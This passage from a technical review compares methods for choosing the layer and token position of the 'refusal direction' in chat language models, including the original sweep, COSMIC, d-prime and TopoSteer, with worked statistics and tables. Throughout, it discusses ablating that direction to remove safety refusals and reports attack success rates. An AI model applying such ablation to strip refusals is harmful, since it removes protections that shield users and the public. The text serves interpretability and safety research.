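The last column follows from the size of the validation set. With 32 prompts, a change of 4 on one of them moves the average by 0.125, and a fall of 4 is not extreme for a measure that can differ by more than 10 between prompts. A different draw of validation prompts could therefore have excluded the Llama-3 70B vector. (The small validation set also biases the winner's reported score.)

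An induce score of 0.126 corresponds to a refusal probability of only 0.53. Llama-3 8B's vector scored 7.681 on the same measure, so two vectors that pass the same filter can differ greatly in how strongly they induce refusal.

The selected vector for Qwen 72B comes from layer 62, just below the highest layer allowed, 63. Bypass scores may have kept improving beyond that limit, in which case the limit partly determined the reported layer. The 13 selected sites vary widely in depth, and some of that variation could come from the filters.

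Arditi and colleagues did not derive the three limits from theory, and other researchers have changed them. Wang and colleagues set the maximum KL divergence at 0.2, which in the two-word example allows a shift from 50:50 to about 79:21. If another Llama-3 8B candidate had a bypass score of -10 and a KL score of 0.15, it would fail the original filter, but under the looser one it would be chosen over the vector from layer 12. Two studies could therefore report different sites for the same model from identical measurements.

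### Averages that hide refusals

The bypass score is an average of log-odds, and a few very low values can outweigh a prompt that the model still refuses. Suppose that a search used only two harmful prompts and had two candidates:

| Candidate | Log-odds on the first prompt | Log-odds on the second prompt | Bypass score | Average probability of a refusal opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | -12 | +2 | -5 | 0.44 |
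| B | -4 | -4 | -4 | 0.02 |

The procedure would choose A because its bypass score is lower. But with A ablated, the model still has a 0.88 probability of starting the second reply with a refusal token, while with B ablated it rarely does so on either prompt. Converting A's average back into a probability would give 0.007, which is badly misleading.

The same thing can happen with 32 prompts. If a candidate left five prompts at +2 and brought the other 27 down to -12, its bypass score would be -9.81, slightly better than the winning score for Llama-3 8B. The bypass score alone can't rule this out, but Arditi and colleagues also tested the selected vectors on full replies, where refusals fell sharply, so it is unlikely that anything this bad happened.

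Counting the prompts that score above zero would reveal the problem. But the count would be a poor replacement for the average, because many good candidates might tie at zero out of 32. A study could rank candidates by the average and report the count as well.

### Replies that the first word misclassifies

The metric also assumes that the first word shows whether the model refuses. Siu and colleagues point out that a reply can start with "I" and then comply, and that a refusal can start with some other word, such as "Here's why I cannot help". If ablating a vector only made refusals start with a word other than "I", the vector would get a low bypass score without making the model any more compliant.

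A compliant reply can also get a very high refusal score. In a 2026 replication on Llama-3.1 8B, adding the refusal direction made the model refuse 99 of 100 harmless prompts. The remaining prompt asked for the first line of a story, and the model wrote one, but the reply scored 8.04, which corresponds to a refusal probability above 0.999. The line began with "As", like refusals that start with "As an AI", so the replication's refusal tokens presumably included "As". Including it helps catch some refusals but also gives high scores to compliant replies that start with the same word.

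These errors do the most harm when they affect candidates unequally. If the same few prompts were misclassified for every candidate, the ranking might hardly change. But a vector that makes the model chattier, with more replies starting with "I", would get too high an induce score compared with other candidates.

For ordinary chat models with stock refusals, the metric seems good enough to find a vector that works. Siu and colleagues used the original selection procedure as a baseline and report that their own rule, which does not use output words, performed comparably in standard settings. The metric is harder to justify for models that phrase their refusals in unusual ways, and for reasoning models, whose first word is part of the chain of thought.

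### Refusal tokens in other languages

A list of refusal tokens works only for the language it was made for. A German refusal might start with "Ich kann", so a metric based on the English "I" would give it a very low score. The model would appear to comply even before ablation, and almost every candidate would seem to remove refusal.

Wang and colleagues therefore made a separate list for each model and language. They gave the model harmful and harmless prompts in that language and chose the opening tokens that were both common in and distinctive of its replies to the harmful prompts. For Qwen2.5 7B, the English list has "I" and "As", and the German list has "Ich" and "Es". "Es" begins "Es tut mir leid" ("I'm sorry"), but it also means "it" and begins many ordinary sentences.

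The lists of refusal tokens also differ between models. In Korean, the token for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B is the first syllable of an apology, while the token for Llama-3.1 8B is a pronoun meaning "I". In Thai, the Llama token is a single letter. Equal scores across languages or models therefore don't necessarily mean that refusal is equally likely.

The metric also affects which prompts are used to compute the direction. Wang and colleagues removed harmful prompts with a negative score before computing the means, so that the activations would relate to refusal. This makes sense if the metric's list of refusal tokens covers the ways the model refuses. If the list is incomplete, the filter removes prompts that the model refuses in other words, and the search then scores candidates with the same incomplete list.

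This is a particular concern when a model rarely refuses. In Yoruba, Llama-3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts without intervention, compared with 1.9% in English, so there were few refusals to show how they typically begin. Directions from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly to most other languages. Wang and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training in Yoruba, which is plausible, but a less reliable token list could also have contributed.

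### Phrase matching and judge models

After the search, researchers usually test the chosen vector on full replies. One test, phrase matching, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. Siu and colleagues use a similar name, "substring matching", for the original selection procedure, but that procedure uses first-token probabilities without generating a reply, and it makes different mistakes from phrase matching.

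Phrase matching takes little compute and is exactly reproducible, but it ignores context. In the 2026 replication, the phrase list flagged 15 of the unmodified model's 100 replies to harmless prompts as refusals, but reading them revealed no real refusals. Some of the prompts were incomplete. One asked the model to categorise a news article without supplying it, and the model replied that it couldn't and asked for the text.

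The list also flagged 3 of 100 replies to harmful prompts after ablation, although the model had complied in all three. One reply contained the phrase "cannot be overstated". These errors raised the measured refusal rate both normally and after ablation. Longer replies are more likely to contain a phrase that falsely matches the list, so the measured rate also depends on the maximum reply length.

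The other option is a judge model, which evaluates the whole reply. Judges can handle unusual wording, but different judges measure different things. Llama Guard 2 classifies a reply as safe or unsafe. WildGuard, which Wang and colleagues used, can classify whether the model refused or complied. StrongREJECT, which Yamaguchi and colleagues used, combines a yes-or-no refusal score with ratings of how specific and convincing the reply is.

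The table below shows what each method should report if it works as designed, for a model whose only refusal token is "I" and a phrase list that includes "I cannot":

| Reply to a harmful request | Refusal metric | Phrase matching | Judge of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts "I can do that!" and gives a harmful answer | refusal | no refusal | harmful |
| Starts "Here's why I cannot help" and refuses | no refusal | refusal | not harmful |
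| Starts "I cannot" but then gives a harmful answer | refusal | refusal | harmful |
| Incoherent text with no refusal phrase | no refusal | no refusal | not harmful |

The last row matters most for choosing a direction. If ablation breaks the model, its outputs count as successes on both word-based measures, but not when a judge scores them for harm. A low refusal rate is therefore more convincing when the attack success rate is also high.

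Judges also make mistakes, which can vary with the material. Wang and colleagues translated non-English prompts and replies into English before giving them to WildGuard, so each verdict depends on the translation as well as the judge. To check translation quality, they translated the test prompts back into English and measured how close in meaning the results were to the originals. The similarity score was 91.4 for Dutch but 72.4 for Yoruba. The check did not cover the models' replies, which may be harder to translate.

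A study can also use a judge during the search. For reasoning models, Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the layer by StrongREJECT scores and by whether the output stayed coherent. This avoids relying on the first word of the output, but the model has to write out its reasoning and answer for every candidate.

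## Other ways to pick the layer

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to the ablation and addition sweep. Some compare activations before and after an intervention, while others rank layers without intervening. The layers selected by these methods are sometimes identical or adjacent, but they can also be far apart.

### Similarity of internal states

COSMIC, the method that Siu and colleagues propose, looks for a vector that makes harmful prompts resemble harmless ones inside the network, and harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. It starts from the usual candidates, five positions at every layer, and uses 180 training prompts and 100 validation prompts of each kind:

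1. Average the activations of the harmful and the harmless training prompts at each layer, and measure the cosine similarity between the two averages.
2. Keep the 10% of layers where the similarity is lowest. A 32-layer model has about three of these evaluation layers.
3. Add a candidate while the model reads the harmless validation prompts, and record the average residual stream at the evaluation layers.
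4. Ablate the same candidate while the model reads the harmful validation prompts, and record the average again.
5. Compare each result with the normal average of the opposite group.
6. Repeat for every candidate and keep the one with the highest total similarity.

Write $\bar{\mathbf{a}}$ for the harmless average and $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ for the harmful one, each joined across the evaluation layers into one long vector. A plus sign marks addition and a minus sign marks ablation. The two cosine terms are

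$$S_{\text{refuse}} = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}}_{+}, \bar{\mathbf{b}}), \qquad S_{\text{comply}} = \cos(\bar{\mathbf{a}}, \bar{\mathbf{b}}_{-})$$

and COSMIC chooses

$$(i^*, l^*) = \arg\max_{(i,\,l)} \left(S_{\text{refuse}} + S_{\text{comply}}\right)$$

Both terms count equally, whereas the original sweep ranks candidates only by how well they remove refusal. COSMIC keeps two of the original filters, the KL limit of 0.1 and the exclusion of the last fifth of the layers. The ranking needs no refusal tokens, but the KL filter still uses output probabilities, even though Siu and colleagues describe the method as entirely independent of the model's outputs.

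With a validation set of the same size, COSMIC also takes as many runs as the sweep. For Llama-3 8B, testing the 160 candidates with 100 prompts of each kind takes about 48,000 short runs.

The choice of evaluation layers is based on the idea that refusal forms before the layers where the two groups differ most. Siu and colleagues call the 10% figure a useful heuristic that may not suit every model. When they applied COSMIC to models that rarely refuse, they chose evaluation layers only from the second half of the network, where they had found the largest differences in ordinary chat models.

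### Where COSMIC and the sweep disagree

Siu and colleagues ran both selection rules with ordinary ablation and addition, and again with affine concept editing, which acts at one layer and restores the harmless average. Each cell gives the token position and then the layer:

| Model | Sweep, ordinary edit | COSMIC, ordinary edit | Sweep, affine edit | COSMIC, affine edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | -5, 25 | -5, 25 | -1, 41 | -1, 32 |
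| Llama-3.1 8B | -5, 11 | -5, 10 | not listed | -2, 14 |
| Llama-3 8B | -5, 12 | -1, 11 | -1, 11 | -1, 12 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | -3, 50 | -3, 49 | -4, 57 | -1, 57 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | -1, 15 | -1, 15 | -1, 15 | -4, 19 |
| Gemma-2 9B | -1, 23 | -2, 23 | -2, 23 | -2, 24 |
| Gemma 7B | -1, 14 | -4, 14 | -1, 14 | -1, 18 |

With the ordinary edit, the two rules never differ by more than one layer, although they choose the same site in only two of the seven models. This is fairly good evidence that the layer the sweep picks doesn't depend much on its list of refusal tokens, at least in models with stock refusals.

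With the affine edit, the layers the rules choose differ by four in Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 7B and by nine in Llama-3.1 70B. Changing the edit also moves COSMIC's choice to a later layer in every model, by up to eight layers. A study that reports only the selection rule therefore omits the edit, which can affect the chosen layer more than the rule does.

The results also depend on the edit. With COSMIC's choices, the attack success rate on Gemma-2 9B was about 0.47 with the ordinary edit and 0.78 with the affine one. On Qwen2.5 72B, the ordinary edit had the higher rate, 0.88 compared with 0.57. Siu and colleagues find COSMIC generally competitive with the sweep but acknowledge that it is occasionally worse.

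They also found no significant differences between the methods on reasoning and truthfulness benchmarks. In Llama-3.1 70B, both rules selected position -5 at layer 25 with the same edit, yet ablation lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.3 points in one case and 4.6 in the other. So a two-point gap between the rules on another model is weak evidence that either selected a less damaging direction.

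### A vector that does nothing can score well

COSMIC has no separate requirement that adding the candidate cause refusal. The two-dimensional example used earlier shows why this can matter. The harmful average was (3, 1), the harmless average was (1, 1), and the direction was (2, 0). Suppose COSMIC measured similarity in that same space:

| Candidate and edit | $S_{\text{refuse}}$ | $S_{\text{comply}}$ | Sum |
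|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), ordinary edit | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.71 |
| (2, 0), affine edit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (0, 0), either edit | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.79 |

With ordinary ablation, the zero vector scores higher than the correct direction. Ablation overshoots the harmless average, which leaves similarity lower than making no edit at all. The affine edit doesn't overshoot, so the correct direction scores higher than the zero vector.

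Something like this may have happened in Gemma-2 27B. Siu and colleagues report that its activations on harmful and harmless prompts are abnormally similar, which raises the score of a vector that changes nothing. COSMIC chose the layer 0 candidate mentioned earlier when it used the ordinary edit, and that candidate removed no refusals. With the affine edit it chose layer 21, and the attack success rate was 0.53.

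The sweep's induce filter should exclude such a vector, and for this model the sweep returned no direction. That failure is more useful because nobody could mistake it for a result.

### The late surge at the last token

Siu and colleagues found another problem in Llama-3.1 70B when they plotted the similarity scores for affine ablation. The scores for the four earlier positions peaked between layers 25 and 35 and then declined, but the score for position -1 rose sharply after that range.

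They suspect an artefact because COSMIC measures activations at the first output token, immediately after position -1. A late intervention at -1 can therefore change those activations strongly without changing whether the model refuses.

In response, they added a median filter. For each of the four earlier positions, it finds the layer with the highest similarity, then takes the median of the four layers. If the peaks were at layers 26, 28, 32 and 34, for example, the median would be 30. The filter does this separately for ablation and addition, and discards a candidate from position -1 if its layer is above both medians.

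The median filter relies on the assumption that the other positions peak where refusal is represented, and that position -1 has no useful direction in later layers. That seems reasonable for this model, but the sweep chose position -1 at layer 41 with the same affine edit. Since the sweep measures the first reply token, the layer 41 vector must have made replies less likely to open with a refusal. It could be an effective direction that the filter would reject, or one that mostly controls the opening word. Testing it on full replies would show which.

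### Selection when every prompt produces a refusal

COSMIC's main advantage should appear when the model's outputs don't show which prompts it would normally refuse. To test this, Siu and colleagues used a system prompt that told the model to refuse every request in the same words. They applied it only to the validation prompts, so it didn't change the candidate vectors.

The original sweep would work poorly on these prompts. The model already refuses harmless requests, so almost any candidate would pass the induce filter, even one that has no effect.

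COSMIC chose the same site as before in 10 of 12 cases (six models with two edits each), including all six with the affine edit. One of the two changes was in Gemma-2 27B, where COSMIC swapped one layer 0 candidate for another, which also shows that a choice of layer can be stable and still be bad.

The other change was in Qwen2.5 72B, where the choice moved from position -3 at layer 49 to position -5 at layer 58. The attack success rate changed by one percentage point, to 0.89. Two sites nine layers apart were about equally good for removing refusal, so the original choice of layer 49 is weak evidence about where refusal has to be.

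When Siu and colleagues also applied the system prompt to the training prompts, only 1 of the 12 sites stayed the same. With the ordinary edit, the attack success rate fell to 0.17 on Qwen2.5 72B but rose from about 0.62 to 0.84 on Llama-3.1 8B. COSMIC can therefore choose among good candidates without using the model's output, but it can't compensate for training prompts that produce poor candidates.

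### Separability and shared growth with depth

Researchers can also choose the layer where the direction best separates harmful from harmless prompts. This takes less compute because it requires no interventions and uses activations they have already recorded to compute the direction.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) measured separability at all 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the effect of steering at eight of them, using 40 harmful and 40 benign prompts. It reports a correlation of 0.945 between separability and the effect of steering.

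Both quantities increase with depth, however, and any two quantities that do so will correlate across layers even if neither affects the other. A partial correlation estimates what remains after accounting for layer number. If separability and steering effect each have a correlation of $c$ with layer number, the partial correlation is

$$r_{\text{partial}} = \frac{0.945 - c^2}{1 - c^2}$$

The result is very sensitive to $c$:

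| Correlation of each measure with layer number | Partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.44 |
| 0.97 | 0.07 |

Billa reports no such control for refusal, so the shared growth could account for a modest part of the correlation or nearly all of it. With only eight layers, a partial correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of the values in the table is that high.

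Billa did control for depth when testing other concepts, such as arithmetic and geography, in Gemma-2-2B. The predictor was the accuracy of the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and checks whether the top word is the right answer. Across five concepts and 26 layers, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.78 with steering effect, and the partial correlation controlling for layer number was 0.51. For geography alone, the partial correlation was 0.37 and not statistically significant.

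These figures suggest that depth explains only part of the relationship. But the control removes only a straight-line trend. Logit lens accuracy stays at zero for most of the network and rises sharply near the end, so some of the shared growth with depth probably remains. Neighbouring layers are also too similar to count as independent observations.

The refusal experiment also shows that separability isn't enough for steering to work. At layers 0 to 2, separability was already 65 to 88%, but steering had no effect or a slightly negative one. At later layers, separability is too close to its maximum to distinguish them well. It was 98.8% at the middle layer and 100% at layer 13, the recommended one, a difference of one prompt out of 80.

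A trained classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to the best layer for steering, because the classifier can separate two groups at almost any depth. In Gemma-2-2B, Billa's classifiers exceeded 93% accuracy at every layer for all five concepts. On a task about continuing sequences, steering at the layer where the classifier was most accurate raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering.

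Layer 13 of 16 is also past the depth limit in the original sweep, which would allow only layers up to 12. That limit is meant to avoid directions that control particular words, whereas Billa argues that alignment with output words makes steering effective. In Billa's examples, steering at layer 13 changed whole replies from refusal to compliance, so that direction did more than block an opening word. But Billa compared layer 13 with layer 0, where steering did nothing, and a layer between the two with high separability would have been a harder test.

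### Ranking layers by d-prime

The discriminability index, or d-prime, can still distinguish layers where accuracy is close to 100%. It projects each training activation onto the direction, then divides the gap between the two group averages by the typical spread within a group:

$$d' = \frac{|m_{+} - m_{-}|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s_{+}^2 + s_{-}^2\right)}}$$

Here $m$ is a group's average projection and $s$ is its standard deviation. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 2, d-prime is 1. If both standard deviations are 0.5, d-prime is 4. If each group's projections follow a bell curve, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 69% of prompts correctly in the first case and 98% in the second. D-prime can keep rising beyond that point, even though accuracy has little room left to improve.

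Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, used d-prime to choose layers in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. They tested five behaviours:

- sycophancy, or agreeing with the user regardless of the facts
- hallucination
- corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction
- survival instinct
- preference for a smaller reward now over a larger one later

None of them is refusal, so the results apply to refusal directions only by analogy.

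A full search covered 22 layers at five steering strengths, or 110 combinations for each behaviour. Using only the layer with the highest d-prime reduced this to five. Hundia and colleagues measured how much of the best layer's improvement over the unsteered model this recovered. For free-form replies, the medians were:

| Where the vector came from | Layer with the highest d-prime | Best of the three highest |
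|---|---|---|
| Average over the reply | 89% | 100% |
| Last token of the prompt | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the reply | 33% | 90% |

The result for the last token of the prompt is the most relevant, because refusal studies often extract from position -1. But Hundia and colleagues computed that vector by giving the model the same request under two opposite system prompts. Refusal studies compare different requests, so differences in topic can also raise d-prime.

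Some results are also far worse than the median of 80%. For hallucination in Llama-3.1 8B, steering at the layer with the highest d-prime raised the behaviour score from 0.28 to 0.44, while steering at the best layer raised it to 0.97. Trying the top three layers helps, but then researchers have to steer the model and judge its replies again.

Hundia and colleagues didn't compare d-prime with picking a random layer or a fixed depth within the same range. If many of the 22 layers work well, these simpler rules could also recover much of the best layer's gain. The method clearly saves compute, but it's less certain how much of its success comes from d-prime.

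### The spread of individual examples

Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, compared choosing layers by discriminability alone with choosing them at random. They tested six persona-steering tasks in five models, computing each vector from about 700 pairs of examples. When they steered at one layer, discriminability alone did worse than random choice in three of the five models.

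Their own method, TopoSteer, measures how much individual examples vary. It takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, treats these differences as points, and finds the shortest network of lines that connects them all. The layer with the longest network gets the highest score. If the differences were (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3), the network would have length 1 + 2 = 3. (The method first rescales the activations so that layers are comparable.)

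More variation among examples makes this network longer but makes d-prime smaller when the group averages stay the same. The two criteria can therefore rank the same layers in opposite orders. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the amount of variation matters for steering because the vector is an average of the individual differences.

The evidence for TopoSteer is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with LayerNavigator, a 2025 method from Sun and colleagues that combines discriminability with how consistently the individual differences point the same way. They report that TopoSteer won 10 of 15 comparisons, tied one and lost four, but that count takes the better of two TopoSteer variants each time. The main variant won seven, tied one and lost seven.

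The largest gains, on Qwen2.5 3B, came from the other variant, which scales every difference to the same length before measuring the network. This result is in tension with the argument that existing methods fail because they ignore length.

TopoSteer would also need adapting for refusal, because the usual harmful and harmless prompts come from separate datasets and have no natural pairs. Pairing them at random would let differences in topic and wording affect the score, so a study would first need pairs of requests that differ mainly in harmfulness.

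### Refusal confidence and causal windows

Separability treats every prompt as either harmful or harmless. Researchers can instead look for the layer whose activations correlate best with refusal confidence, a graded score for how strongly the model refuses a prompt. This may help to distinguish refusal from harm if the prompts include harmful requests that the model answers.

Selecting by correlation with refusal confidence gave layer 42 of 48 on Qwen3-Next-80B, close to the output and well beyond the original sweep's depth limit of 38.4. A late layer is unsurprising because its activations should reflect most of the processing that leads to a refusal. But a layer's activations can correlate strongly with refusal even if intervening there works poorly, so the choice still needs a causal test.

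Another criterion uses that test to measure how much an intervention at each layer changes the model's behaviour. It then adds up the effects over windows of five neighbouring layers and selects the window with the largest sum. Suppose one layer had an effect of 0.6 and its four nearest neighbours had 0.05 each, while five neighbouring layers elsewhere had 0.2 each. The window around the strong layer would score 0.8 and the other would score 1.0, so the second window would be selected.

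Adding up the effects across a five-layer window makes the choice less dependent on one noisy layer, but favours broad effects over narrow ones. The sum also may not predict the effect of intervening at all five layers together. If every layer in the window changes the same later computation, a second intervention may add little to the first.

Studies that use these windows choose the layers for detecting a harmful request separately from the layers for steering. Billa's results support this, because many harmful prompts could be detected from the first few layers, but steering there had no effect.

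### Grid search and manual selection

The most direct approach is to steer at each of several layers in turn, have a judge assess the replies, and keep the layer with the best results. SteeringSafety, a benchmark for steering methods, searches every second layer between the 25th and 80th percentiles of depth. In a 32-layer model, a search starting at layer 8 would cover the nine even-numbered layers from 8 to 24.

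Using a grid makes it practical to generate full replies, but the search will miss any layer the grid leaves out. The grid in the example would miss layer 11, which the sweep selected for Llama-3.1 8B. Skipping one layer probably makes little difference to the refusal rate, but it matters when comparing layer numbers across studies. Two studies could differ by one layer just because one tested only even-numbered layers.

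If a search tests only layers between 25% and 80% of the model's depth, the best layer it finds is in the middle of the network partly because of that range.

Marshall and colleagues chose the layer for affine concept editing by hand. They considered only position -1, used Llama-3 70B to judge refusals, and inspected the results for each direction, according to Siu and colleagues. Their choices, converted to the layer-input convention, were layer 15 for Llama-3 8B and layer 14 for Gemma 7B. With the same edit, the sweep selected layer 11 for Llama and layer 14 for Gemma, and COSMIC selected layers 12 and 18.

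Manual inspection can catch problems that a single score misses, such as a layer that removes refusal but produces strange replies. But another researcher may weigh the same results differently, so Siu and colleagues left manual selection out of their tests on newer models.

### The criteria compared

| Criterion | What it measures | Cost | Known failure or main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| COSMIC | Whether an intervention makes each group's activations resemble the other's | As many short runs as the sweep for the same number of prompts | Chose a layer 0 vector in Gemma-2 27B; late scores at position -1 can mislead it |
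| Separability | How accurately a layer distinguishes the two groups | Very little beyond extraction | Many layers score near 100%, and some separable layers don't steer |
| d-prime | The gap between groups relative to the spread within them | Very little beyond extraction | The top layer can be far from the best, and the 2026 tests did not include refusal |
| TopoSteer | How much the differences within matched pairs vary | Very little beyond extraction | Needs matched pairs; its main variant did no better than LayerNavigator overall |
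| Correlation with refusal confidence | How closely activations follow the strength of refusal | A confidence score for every prompt | May choose a late layer that records the decision but doesn't control it |
| Five-layer causal windows | The summed effect of interventions at neighbouring layers | Interventions at every layer | Separate effects may not add up when applied together |
| Grid search with a judge | The behaviour of the steered model in full replies | Full replies and judgements for every setting | Misses layers outside or between the grid points and inherits the judge's errors |
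| Manual selection | A researcher's assessment of judged replies | Full replies, judgements and human time | Another researcher may choose a different layer |

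## How much the chosen layer and position vary

Two studies of a refusal direction can differ in the layer and token position used, the vector computed, or the effect measured on the model, and any of these differences can occur without the others. For example, when COSMIC's choice for Qwen2.5 72B moved from layer 49 to layer 58, the attack success rate changed by only one percentage point.

Comparing layer numbers therefore gives only weak evidence about whether anything important has changed. Researchers need cosine similarity to compare the vectors themselves, and refusal rates on the same prompts to compare their effects.

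### How different two vectors are

Suppose that two studies find unit directions $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ with a cosine similarity of $c$. If an activation lies along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$, ablating $\hat{\mathbf{s}}$ leaves this share of it in place:

$$\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\left(\hat{\mathbf{r}} - \hat{\mathbf{s}}\hat{\mathbf{s}}^{\mathsf{T}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}\right) = 1 - c^2$$

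| Cosine similarity | Angle | Share of one direction removed by ablating the other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 16° | 92% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 81% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 56% |
| 0.42 | 65° | 18% |
| 0.10 | 84° | 1% |

If two directions have a cosine of 0.9, ablating one still leaves almost a fifth of the component along the other. A cosine of 0.10 is close to no overlap for the purposes of ablation, although it is more than chance would give. Two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama-3 8B's residual stream, typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative.

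Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), from the group behind COSMIC, ran an experiment related to how much a vector can change before its effect does in a later paper, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. In four models, they ablated the refusal direction but used only its largest coordinates to measure how much to subtract. When those coordinates held 95% of the direction's squared length, the edit kept over 90% of its attack success rate. A vector with only those coordinates has a cosine of $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.97, with the full direction. Performance fell sharply only when the kept coordinates held less than about half of the squared length, which corresponds to a cosine below about 0.71.

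This is only a rough guide to what happens when a study changes its prompts or extraction site, because dropping the smallest coordinates is a mild change and the edit still subtracted along the full direction.

Moving to a neighbouring layer probably changes the vector less than moving to another token, because the residual stream is a running sum. At a fixed position,

$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l+1)} = \mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} + \mathbf{d}_i^{(l)}$$

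where $\mathbf{d}_i^{(l)}$ is what layer $l$ adds on average for harmful prompts minus what it adds for harmless ones. If $\mathbf{d}$ is a fifth as long as $\mathbf{r}$ and perpendicular to it, the vectors at the two layers have a cosine of 0.98. After five additions of that size, all perpendicular to the original vector and to each other, the cosine is still 0.91. Real additions vary in size and direction, but each layer's vector starts from the one before it.

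Two token positions are not linked by such a sum, which may be why Zhao and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the directions extracted at the last instruction token and at position -1 in Llama-2.

### Thirteen models under one selection rule

Arditi and colleagues applied the same sweep to 13 models. The table gives each selected site, with layers counted from 0 and depth as a fraction of the model's layers:

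| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Position | Bypass score | Induce score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | -1 | -4.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | -1 | -5.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | -1 | -5.1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | -1 | -4.2 | 1.9 |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | -5 | -6.7 | 2.0 |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | -1 | -11.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | -2 | -14.4 | 6.7 |
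| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | -1 | -12.2 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | -1 | -5.3 | 5.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | -1 | -4.4 | 2.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | -1 | -4.6 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | -5 | -9.7 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | -5 | -7.8 | 0.1 |

The relative depth of the chosen layer ranges from 0.26 in Llama-2 70B to 0.78 in Qwen 72B. Eight of the 13 models fall between 0.50 and 0.65, so the middle of the network is a fair first guess. All four models below 0.50 are Llama models, but Llama-2 13B is at 0.65, so model family does not determine the depth.

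A rule based on relative depth can fail badly, as it does for the three Llama-2 models. The sweep selected layer 21 of 80 for the 70B model. Using the same relative depth as in the 7B model would have given layer 35, and using that of the 13B model would have given layer 52.

The vectors for Qwen 72B, Llama-2 13B and Llama-3 70B only just passed the filters. Without them, relative depth would still range from 0.26 to 0.63, so borderline passes can't explain all of the spread.

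Nine of the selected vectors come from position -1, three from -5 and one from -2. Position -5 appears to be the end-of-turn marker in Yi's template, as it is in Llama-3's. In Gemma, position -2 is the word "model", which names the next speaker. The template does not determine the choice. The selected position differs between Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and between Yi 6B and Yi 34B, although the models in each pair share a template.

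Within some model families, the bypass scores, which measure the effect of ablation, vary much less than the sites. The three Llama-2 vectors come from very different depths, but their bypass scores are within 1 of each other. The four Qwen vectors range in depth from 0.53 to 0.78, and their bypass scores are within 1.2 of each other. Comparisons between families are less reliable because the sweep used different refusal tokens for some of them.

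The vectors for the two Llama-3 models both come from position -5 at similar relative depths (0.38 and 0.31), but their induce scores are 7.7 and 0.1.

### Base, fine-tuned and instruct models

Further training can also change the chosen position without changing the layer. Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the sweep on three versions of Llama-3.1 8B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and Meta's instruct model. The sweep chose layer 11 in all three, but at position -4 in the base model, -2 in the fine-tuned version and -1 in the instruct model.

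The three versions are a base model and two models trained from it separately, not consecutive stages of one training run. Training for the fine-tuned version used the public dataset Tulu 3, and Meta trained the instruct model.

The positions also refer to different tokens. The base model has no chat template, so Du and colleagues wrote one that ends with a line break, the word "Assistant" and a colon. If each of these is one token, position -4 is the last token of the user's request. The base model's direction would then come from the kind of position that Zhao and colleagues associate with harmfulness, and the instruct model's from the kind they associate with refusal.

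Despite the shared layer, the base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the other two. Du and colleagues also tried some of the directions in the other versions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts:

| Model tested | Source of the direction | Harmful prompts refused: normally / after ablation | Harmless prompts refused after addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 21% / 17% | 59% |
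| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 99% / 79% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | 99% / 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 98% / 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | Fine-tuned | 98% / 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 98% / 95% | 8% |

In the instruct model, all three directions come from layer 11, but the model still refuses between 1% and 95% of harmful prompts, depending on which direction is ablated. Adding the fine-tuned model's direction induces refusal almost as well as adding the instruct model's own, but ablating it is much less effective at removing refusal. Someone who tested only addition would conclude these two directions were nearly interchangeable.

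A direction's effect also depends on the model it is applied to. The fine-tuned model's direction reduced refusal by 20 percentage points in the fine-tuned model and by 62 in the instruct model. The sweep always returns the best candidate that passes its filters, even if ablating that candidate leaves the model refusing most harmful prompts.

The evidence for the base model's site is particularly weak. That model refused only 21 of the 100 harmful prompts before ablation and 17 after, a difference that could easily be chance.

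Du and colleagues conclude that later training changes the refusal direction. For comparison, they extracted truthfulness directions, which were very similar in all three model versions, so this much training does not change every direction. But they took the truthfulness directions from the same layer and the last input token in every version, whereas the refusal directions came from three positions. Some of the low similarity between the refusal directions could therefore come from where they were extracted.

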